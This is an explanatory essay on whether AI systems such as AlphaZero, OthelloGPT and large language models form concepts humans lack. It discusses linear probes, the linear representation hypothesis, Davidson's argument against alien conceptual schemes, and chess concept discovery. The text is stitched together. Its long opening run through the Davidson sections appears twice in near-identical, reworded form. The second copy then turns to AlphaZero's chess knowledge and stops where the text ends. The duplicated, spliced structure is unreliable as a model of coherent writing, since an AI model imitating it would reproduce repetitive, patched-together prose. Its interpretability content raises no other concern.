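# Machine concepts that humans have no word for, and whether moral concepts could be among them

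## What would it mean for a machine to have a concept that people lack?

A machine-only concept is one that a trained computer system uses and that no human yet has. "Concept" here means a reusable way of grouping cases that helps its user judge or act in new ones. Someone with the concept of a beak can pick out the beak on an unfamiliar bird. Machine-learning systems learn their groupings from data or practice, usually without anyone specifying them, so these may not match the ones people use. The best-documented candidates come from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, have supplied many others, which are more doubtful. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained systems, look for such concepts. Philosophers of language have argued for much longer about whether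 anyone could recognise a way of thinking wholly unlike their own. Both literatures bear on whether a machine could form a moral concept that humans lack.

### Activations and directions

A neural network is made up of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation. OthelloGPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello, has eight layers. Its activation at each step is a list of 512 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

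A single number in the list often has no clear meaning, but a direction in the space is more likely to have one. A direction is another list of the same length, v, and an activation z lies far along it when the sum v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … is large. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness, where an activation far along the furriness direction means that the network is representing its input, at that layer, as strongly involving fur. The same activation can lie more or less far along thousands of other directions, so one list of numbers can represent many concepts at once. A direction that stands for a concept is called a concept vector.

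The idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if adding one fixed list of numbers turned a female word into its male counterpart.

To find the direction for a concept they already have in mind, researchers collect labelled inputs and fit a linear probe, a set of weights that predicts the label from the activation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test this, researchers add some amount of the direction to the activation and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the concept.

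OthelloGPT is a small example of both steps. Li and colleagues trained it on sequences of legal moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the board or the rules. A linear probe that sorted squares into black, white and empty classified at most 75 per cent of them correctly, compared with about 62 per cent for always guessing the most likely colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead sorted squares into mine, yours and empty, relative to the player whose turn it was, and the linear probe's accuracy rose above 99 per cent. When they pushed the activation along these directions to flip a disc, the network predicted moves for the altered board, and its errors fell from 2.7 per position to 0.1. Everyone who plays board games has the concepts "mine" and "yours", so this was not a concept that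 people lack, and the earlier researchers had tested for the wrong human category.

### How far the linear assumption holds

The claim that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists supporting results for concepts including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

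The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is very probably false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which they use for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it.

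Even the circle is less tidy than it looked. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation around the weekday ring of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day, then changed abruptly between days. Mentioning an early or late hour shifted the representation by about 6 degrees at most, while neighbouring days lie at least 44 degrees apart. An irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. As far as these tests can tell, a point between Monday and Tuesday on a fitted curve represents nothing, though someone looking for machine-only concepts might mistake it for an unnamed idea about time because English has no word for it.

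The weak claim that some concepts are directions is safe but nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone making such a claim to name the model, layer, concept and data, and to state whether the network uses the concept or whether it is merely readable from the activations. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that relations that appear often in training text, such as country and capital, tend to take a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, tend not to. Other work had found that models learn both relations well, so a search confined to directions can miss things the model has learned.

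*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes a vector added to an activation from the weights used to read one. Both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length, but they are different mathematical objects and change differently when the activations are rewritten in new coordinates. If each activation h becomes Ah, the added vector v must become Av to have the same effect, while the reading weights w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, applied to w) to give the same readings. An accurate probe is therefore evidence for a claim about the reading weights, and a successful push is evidence for a claim about the added vector. Someone who reports "the direction for X" may have shown only one of them.

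The linear assumption is therefore useful for finding concepts, and a direction that passes both tests is decent evidence that a network has one. But this kind of search has known blind spots, so failing to find such a direction is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

### What makes something a concept

So far, "concept" has meant whatever a researcher had in mind when fitting a probe. A concept that nobody has in mind needs a fuller definition. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it is minimal, with nothing irrelevant included. They test a candidate by teaching it to another agent, and count it as a concept if it helps that agent with the task. They also assume that a concept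 is a vector in AlphaZero's activations, which they call a strong assumption, and they accept that they may miss concepts that take another form.

This fits well with defining a concept by what it lets its owner do, and neither version mentions words. They differ over transfer. A child may have a concept but be very bad at teaching it, so transferability seems better as evidence of a concept than as part of the definition. The choice of pupil also matters. In the first round of the AlphaZero work, the pupil was another AI program, so a concept could pass that test even if no human could learn it.

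Under either definition, a single brilliant move is not a concept, because one move is not a way of grouping cases. The usual example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished expert commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suppose that some general pattern lay behind it, but add that nobody has yet understood the pattern. Until someone does, the move only suggests that there was a concept.

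### Human concepts, machine concepts and their overlap

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of both papers, pictures human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only machines know. In her view, most interpretability research has tried to fit M into the overlap by looking inside machines for ideas that people already had.

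The picture is useful but less precise than it looks, because something can be in M−H without strictly being a new concept. In the AlphaZero paper, H covers vocabulary, concepts, knowledge and the associated abilities, and superhuman knowledge includes both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have.

Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts humans and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather call what it tracks sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways no one has identified.

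H, the set of concepts people have, grows when a person learns a machine's concept, which then moves from M−H into the overlap between H and the machine's set, M. H also varies from person to person. A grandmaster has many chess concepts that a beginner lacks, so a claim that no human has some chess concept needs a comparison with the strongest players.

### No word, no concept, no hope

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Someone feeds medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data into a data-mining system. The system identifies a crucial factor and locates it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known parasite, or a disease that nobody had detected or named. Or it might cut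 across "disease", "violence" and every other category people have, so that they would hardly know what to look for. At first, people can't tell these possibilities apart, because all they have is a set of unlabeled cases.

Sometimes people have a concept but no single word for it, which is called a lexical gap. English has no one word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm, cosy sociability, or the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time, yet Hewitt and colleagues explain both in a line or two. They grant that a description, perhaps a long and clumsy one, may exist for any machine concept as well. They argue for coining new words on practical grounds, since people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would never come up with "houseboat".

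People may also lack the concept itself and still be able to learn it. Before relativity theory, nobody had its idea of simultaneity, in which two events can happen at the same time for one observer and at different times for another who is moving relative to the first. Students now learn it routinely. The chess concepts from AlphaZero are another example, if the evidence that grandmasters learned them holds up. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) places such concepts in the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance.

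A machine might also have concepts that matter to its computation but that no human could ever understand, however they were explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Whether any exist is an open question. They state a conjecture, Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, or most of it in the weaker version. They don't argue for it, and they admit that their field depends on something like it being true.

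Examples of alien concepts are imaginary, because people cannot spell out a concept they lack. Cappelen and Dever describe a map-making AI that can redesign its own methods. It gradually adopts stranger projections and non-Euclidean geometry, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and makes each symbol's meaning depend on all the others. Eventually people can no longer recognise its products as maps. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued by analogy that people whose mental age stays at nine cannot grasp some of what other adults can, so beings whose minds exceed ours by as much might have thoughts we cannot grasp.

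Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a case that complicates the analogy. A child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow and never will be able to. The child has every concept the explanation needs (king, move, check) and lacks only the ability to keep the whole combination in mind. Much of the difficulty in following a machine's reasoning could be of this kind, where the reasoning is too long or too tangled for people even though they have all the concepts it uses.

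The lack of an English label therefore establishes very little. *Jeong* lacks one, and the OthelloGPT directions would have seemed to lack one for as long as researchers were asking about black and white. The label could also be missing for a concept that people could learn in a month, a concept that no teaching could convey, or an artefact, which is a pattern produced by the data, the training or the measuring tool with no concept behind it. Telling these apart takes different evidence. If people can sort new cases correctly from a description in familiar terms, only the word was missing. If they fail at first and succeed after studying examples, they have probably learned something, though it may be a new use for old concepts. Nothing comparable could show that a concept is beyond everyone, because however many lessons fail, the teaching could be at fault.

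### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

Some philosophers have held that the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes no sense. The classic argument is in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. The paper argues against total failure of translation as part of an attack on conceptual relativism, the view that different cultures or periods may organise experience through systems of concepts so different that nobody could translate between them.

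1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, and two schemes differ only if nobody can translate one language into the other.
2. To treat some activity as speech, we have to credit the speaker with finely detailed beliefs and intentions, and we cannot do that without translating what the speaker says.
3. If a relativist wants to identify a scheme without translating it, the remaining option is that it "fits" experience. But fitting all possible evidence is simply being true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true and yet untranslatable.
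4. We have no grasp of truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation into a language we know.

So the idea of a true but untranslatable scheme has no content. The fourth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" for each sentence in that language. If the language is foreign, the right-hand side has to be a translation of the quoted sentence.

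Davidson also argues that we couldn't identify an alien conceptual scheme through intermediaries. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating it. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian.

Davidson's premise that conceptual schemes are languages is the easiest part of his argument to resist when the argument is applied to machines. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects that Davidson refuted only a special notion of a scheme, taken from W. V. Quine, as a language with its sentences held true. AlphaZero illustrates this objection because it produces moves and evaluations and has no sentences to translate. A Davidsonian can answer that it therefore has no concepts, but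 that would only settle how to use the word "concept". A system can still group positions in a way that helps it win and that no player knew.

Recognising a mind also depends less on translating its speech once the interpreter can look inside. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes computational interpretation, which starts from the algorithm a system runs and the states it is in. The OthelloGPT experiments were a modest example. Without translating anything, researchers showed which distinction the network drew by changing its internal states and watching its moves. Cappelen and Dever make two further points. We might recognise that some activity sorts objects into categories and find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Or translation might not apply at all, because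 it works by attributing beliefs and desires and an AI system may have none. In Davidson's defence, though, I think a thing without beliefs is an odd candidate for having concepts in his sense.

The step about truth in Davidson's argument is stronger. In chess, winning can replace truth as the measure of success, and it needs no translation. But people and the program share that measure, and without it nobody could tell a useful unfamiliar grouping from a useless one. Recognizing an unfamiliar concept therefore still requires common ground, as Davidson said it must. This part of his argument has the most force for moral concepts, because morality has no agreed measure of success.

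The conclusion is open to doubt even if every premise is true. Nagel read Davidson as holding that nothing in reality is beyond human thought. Edward replies that this doesn't follow, because our language might be able to state every truth even if some of those statements were too hard for us to understand, as the forced mate is for the child.

### Partial failure and teaching by example

The machine-only concepts that researchers look for are local, meaning that people and the machine share the surrounding context. AlphaZero and a grandmaster, for example, share the board, the pieces, the rules and the aim. Davidson allows that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate in another language matches. He writes that "we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough", because everything around the gap translates well.

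Davidson's argument about partial failure of translation is harder to rebut. We have to work out a person's beliefs and meanings together, so to interpret anyone we must assume that they are right about most things. This is called the principle of charity. If a friend with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a yawl, we conclude that the friend uses "yawl" differently or, given other evidence, that the friend made a mistake. Davidson argues that no general principle forces us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts instead of different beliefs.

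This worry applies to chess. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts they found often combine familiar ones in ways that depart from human principles of play, and they conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people in how it connects concepts to positions. We could describe that as a new concept or as a difference in when AlphaZero applies the old ones, and I doubt the evidence requires either description over the other.

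## What would it mean for a machine to have a concept that people lack?

A machine-only concept is one that a trained computer system uses and that no human yet has. A concept here is a reusable way of grouping cases that helps whoever has it to judge or act in new ones. Someone with the concept of a beak, for instance, can pick out the beak on a bird they have never seen. Machine-learning systems learn their groupings from data or practice, usually without anyone specifying them, so these groupings may not match the ones people use. The best-documented candidates for machine-only concepts come from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, have supplied many others, but these are more doubtful. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained systems, look for such concepts.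 Philosophers of language have argued for much longer about whether anyone could recognise a way of thinking wholly unlike their own. Both literatures bear on whether a machine could form a moral concept that humans lack.

### Activations and directions

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is called its activation. OthelloGPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello, has eight layers, and its activation at each step is a list of 512 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

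Directions in the space are easier to interpret than single numbers in the list, which often have no clear meaning. A direction is another list of the same length, v, and an activation z lies far along it when the sum v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … is large. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If an activation lies far along the furriness direction, the network is representing its input, at that layer, as strongly involving fur. The same activation can lie more or less far along thousands of other directions, so one list of numbers can carry many concepts at once. A direction that represents a concept in this way is called a concept vector.

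The idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if adding the same list of numbers could turn any female word into its male counterpart.

Researchers find the direction for a concept they already have in mind by collecting labelled inputs and fitting a linear probe, a set of weights that predicts the label from the activation. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activation, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add some amount of the direction to the activation and check whether the output changes as they would expect for that concept.

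OthelloGPT is a small example of both steps. Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal next moves from sequences of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. A linear probe that sorted squares into black, white and empty got at most 75 per cent of them right, compared with about 62 per cent for always guessing the most likely colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead sorted squares into mine, yours and empty, relative to the player whose turn it was, and the linear probe's accuracy rose above 99 per cent. When they shifted the network's activations along the directions the probe had found to flip a disc, the network predicted moves for the altered board. Its errors, measured against that board, fell from 2.7 per position to 0.1. Everyone who plays board games has the concepts "mine"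 and "yours", but the earlier researchers had tested for the wrong human category.

### How far the linear assumption holds

The claim that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists supporting results for concepts including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

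The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is very probably false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and use those circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it.

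Even the weekday circle is less smooth than it looked. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation around the weekday ring of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day, then jumped in the gaps between days. Neighbouring days lie at least 44 degrees apart, but mentioning an early or late hour shifted the representation by about 6 degrees at most, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. These tests suggest that a point between Monday and Tuesday on a fitted curve represents nothing, so its lack of an English name doesn't make it a machine-only concept.

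The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Results also vary with the test: one set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of king-and-queen analogies on one benchmark and under 30 per cent on a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and to state whether the network uses the concept or it can merely be read from the activations. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, tend to be represented linearly, as directions, while rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive, tend not to be. Other work had found that models learn both relations well, so a search confined to directions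 can miss things a model has learned.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish a vector added to an activation from a set of weights used to read one. A computer stores both as lists of the same length, but they are different mathematical objects. If all the activations are rewritten in new coordinates, so that h becomes Ah, the added vector v must become Av to have the same effect, while the reading weights w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, applied to w) to give the same readings. An accurate probe and a successful push are therefore evidence for different claims, and someone who reports "the direction for X" may have shown only one of them.

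Assuming that concepts are linear is therefore a useful way to search for them, although the search is known to miss some. Finding a direction that passes both tests is decent evidence that a network has a concept, but failing to find one is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

### What makes something a concept

So far, "concept" has meant whatever a researcher had in mind when fitting a probe, but that definition can't cover a concept nobody has in mind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it is minimal, with nothing irrelevant included. They apply the definition by testing transfer, so a candidate counts as a concept if teaching it to another agent helps that agent with the task.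 They also assume that a concept is a vector in AlphaZero's activations, which they call a strong assumption, and accept that they may miss concepts that are not represented this way.

This fits well with defining a concept by what it lets its owner do, and neither definition mentions words, but they differ on transferability. Transferability seems better treated as evidence of a concept than as part of its definition, since a child may have a concept and be very bad at teaching it. The test also depends on who the pupil is. In the first round of the AlphaZero work, the pupil was another AI program, so a concept could pass and still be beyond every human.

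Under either definition, a single brilliant move is not a concept, because one move is not a way of grouping cases. The usual example of knowledge that only a machine has is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suppose that some general pattern lay behind it, but they add that nobody has yet understood the pattern, so for now the move is only a hint that there was a concept.

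### Human concepts, machine concepts and their overlap

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of both papers, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only machines know. On this view, most interpretability research has tried to fit M into the overlap by looking inside machines for ideas that people already had.

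The picture is useful but less precise than it looks. In the AlphaZero paper, H covers vocabulary, concepts, knowledge and the abilities that go with them, and "superhuman knowledge" includes new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge as well as knowledge that people lack. Something can therefore be in M−H without being a new concept in any strict sense.

Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts humans and machines seem to share would prove different on inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather call it sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways no one has identified.

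H also grows when a person learns a machine's concept, which moves that concept from M−H into the overlap between M and H. A grandmaster's H contains many concepts that a beginner's lacks, so a claim that no human has some chess concept needs a comparison with the strongest players.

### Three kinds of absence

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Someone feeds medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data into a data-mining system. The system identifies a crucial factor and flags it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known parasite, or a disease that nobody had detected or named. Or it might cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category people have, so that they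 would hardly know what to look for. When the results first come in, people can't tell these possibilities apart, because all they have is a set of unlabelled cases.

Sometimes people lack only a word for a concept, which is called a lexical gap. Dutch has *gezelligheid* for a warm, cosy sociability and Korean has *jeong* for an affection that develops only over time. English has no single word for either, but Hewitt and colleagues explain both in a line or two. They grant that any machine concept may also have a description, though perhaps a long and clumsy one. They argue for coining new words on practical grounds, because people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would never build on that idea to form a word like "houseboat".

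People may also lack the concept itself but be able to learn it. Before relativity theory, nobody had its concept of simultaneity, on which two events can happen at the same time for one observer and at different times for another who is moving. Students now learn it routinely. The chess concepts from AlphaZero are another example, if the evidence that grandmasters learned them holds up. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, place such concepts in the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance.

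A machine might also have concepts that matter to its computation but that no amount of effort, translation or explanation could make intelligible to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). It is an open question whether any exist. They state a conjecture, Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, or most of it in the weaker version. They offer no argument for the conjecture, but acknowledge that interpretability research depends on something like it being true.

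Examples of alien concepts are imaginary. Cappelen and Dever describe a map-making AI that is allowed to redesign its own methods. It gradually adopts stranger projections and non-Euclidean geometry, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and makes each symbol's meaning depend on the others, until people can no longer recognise its products as maps. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued by analogy that such concepts are possible. People whose mental age stays at nine cannot understand some of what other adults can, so beings that surpass us by as much might have thoughts we cannot understand.

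A case in Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) complicates the analogy. A child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can never follow. The child has every concept the explanation requires and lacks only the capacity to hold the combination in mind. Much of the difficulty in following a machine's reasoning could likewise come from its length or complexity rather than from a concept that people lack.

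The lack of an English label therefore establishes very little. *Jeong* has no English label, and the OthelloGPT directions would have seemed to have none while researchers were asking about black and white. The same is true of a concept that a month's teaching would convey, a concept that no teaching would convey, and an artefact, a pattern that comes from the data, the training or the measuring tool and has no concept behind it. We need different evidence to tell these possibilities apart. If people can sort new cases correctly from a description in familiar terms, they lacked only the word. If they fail at first and succeed after studying examples, they have probably learned something, though it may be a new use for old concepts. No comparable test could show that a concept is beyond everyone, because a better teacher might still succeed however many lessons fail.

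### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

Some philosophers have held that the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes no sense. The classic argument is in Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), which attacks conceptual relativism, the view that different cultures or periods may organise experience through systems of concepts so different that nobody could translate between them. His argument against total failure of translation runs roughly as follows.

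1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, and two schemes differ only if nobody can translate one language into the other.
2. To treat some activity as speech, we have to credit the speaker with finely detailed beliefs and intentions, and we cannot do that without translating what the speaker says.
3. If a relativist wants to identify a scheme without translating it, the best remaining option is that it "fits" experience. But fitting all possible evidence is simply being true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true and yet untranslatable.
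4. We have no grasp of truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation into a language we know.

The argument about truth relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". For a foreign language, the right-hand side has to be a translation of the quoted sentence. The argument concludes that the notion of a true but untranslatable conceptual scheme has no content.

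Davidson also rejects an indirect argument for alien conceptual schemes. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. Plutonian would then seem to embody a scheme alien to ours. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they seemed to tell us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian.

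For machines, the easiest of Davidson's premises to resist is that conceptual schemes are languages. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects that Davidson refuted only a special notion of a scheme, taken from W. V. Quine, as a language together with the sentences its speakers accept. AlphaZero doesn't fit that notion, because it produces moves and evaluations and has no sentences to translate. A Davidsonian can answer that AlphaZero therefore has no concepts, but this would settle only how to use the word "concept". It would leave open whether a system can group positions in a way that helps it win and that no human player knew.

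Recognising a mind also depends less on translating its speech once the interpreter can look inside. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers describes computational interpretation, which starts from the algorithm a system runs and the states it is in. The OthelloGPT experiments were a modest instance, in which researchers showed which distinction the network drew by changing its internal states and watching its moves, without translating anything. Cappelen and Dever add that we might recognise that some activity sorts objects into categories and find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. They also argue that translation might not apply at all, because it works by attributing beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have none. This last point also weakens the case for machine concepts,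 since a thing without beliefs is an odd candidate for having concepts in Davidson's sense.

Davidson's step about truth is stronger. In chess, we can judge a concept without appealing to truth, because winning is a measure of success that needs no translation. But people and the program share this measure, and without it nobody could tell a useful unfamiliar grouping from a useless one. So recognizing such a concept still depends on common ground, as Davidson said it must. Morality has no agreed measure of success, so this part of his argument is the strongest when applied to moral concepts.

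Nagel read Davidson as holding that nothing in reality is beyond human thought. Edward replies that this doesn't follow even if we accept every premise, because our language might be able to state every truth while some of those statements remained too hard for us to understand, as the forced mate is for the child.

### Partial failure and teaching by example

The machine-only concepts that researchers look for are local. AlphaZero and a grandmaster, for example, share the board, the pieces, the rules and the aim. Davidson allows for such cases. He writes that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate in another language matches, and that "we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough", because everything around the gap translates well.

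Davidson's argument about partial failure is harder to answer. An interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, and can only begin by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. If a friend with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a yawl, we conclude that the friend uses "yawl" differently. With other evidence, we would conclude that the friend had made a mistake. Davidson argues that no general principle forces us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs.

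The worry applies to chess. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts they found often combine familiar ones in ways that depart from human principles of play, and they conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people in how it connects concepts to positions. One could call that a new concept or a different opinion about when the old concepts apply, and it is not obvious that any evidence would settle which it is. The distinction matters less if a concept is defined by its use, because the test is then whether a learner who picks up the new grouping can handle positions they couldn't handle before.

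People can also learn a concept they cannot yet translate, since translation requires both sides to have the content already and teaching does not. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of learning integration, and warn that coining a word is not enough. People could stipulate that "gloobish" means "whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes" and understand no more than before. To have the concept, they must be able to apply it themselves, and a natural way to learn this is to study cases, as children do with "dog". Davidson's own example of a legitimate new idea, relativistic simultaneity, had no equivalent in the older physics, and physicists extended their language to express it. A concept that people cannot translate today may be easy to translate once enough of them have learned it.

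Davidson's argument still applies when there is no shared ground at all, as with the last maps of the map-making AI. He would deny that calling them maps means anything, while Nagel would say they might still be maps. Either way, a researcher who came across them couldn't tell them from noise, so people can hope to identify only the machine concepts that overlap somewhere with what people already do or understand.

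## How were new chess concepts found in AlphaZero, and did grandmasters learn them?

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it learned any chess ideas its network represents without people. That makes it a promising place to look for concepts that only machines have. For the same reason, it was rather surprising that much of what researchers first found in the network was familiar.

### Human ideas without human games

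AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, called the policy, and an estimate of the game's result, called the value. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then applies the network repeatedly to possible continuations, focusing mostly on the promising ones. AlphaZero uses the results to choose its move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero's network without its search. They started with concepts that can be written as formulas, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or how freely a player's pieces can move. Some of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the team wrote another 116. They applied the formulas to positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes to predict the results from AlphaZero's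 activations, at every layer and at many points in training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, and began to improve quickly only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Since the probes had done poorly on the same positions before training, the improvement must have come from what the network had learned.

In a second test, the researchers examined what the value estimate depended on by trying to predict it using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens on each side. The weights for the pieces were meaningless at the start of training, but after about 128,000 steps they had settled close to the values taught to beginners, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and world champion from 2000 to 2007, watched games between versions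 of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of what pieces were worth and the version at 32,000 had a solid one. He thought the later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety. The fits to the value estimate showed much the same order of learning.

The match with human concepts is far from perfect. For example, one probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look a little way ahead because its search may stop halfway through an exchange, whereas Stockfish searches exchanges more deeply, so its score doesn't have to anticipate how they will turn out. So the network had something like the human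 idea of who stands better, but it also took some account of upcoming moves.

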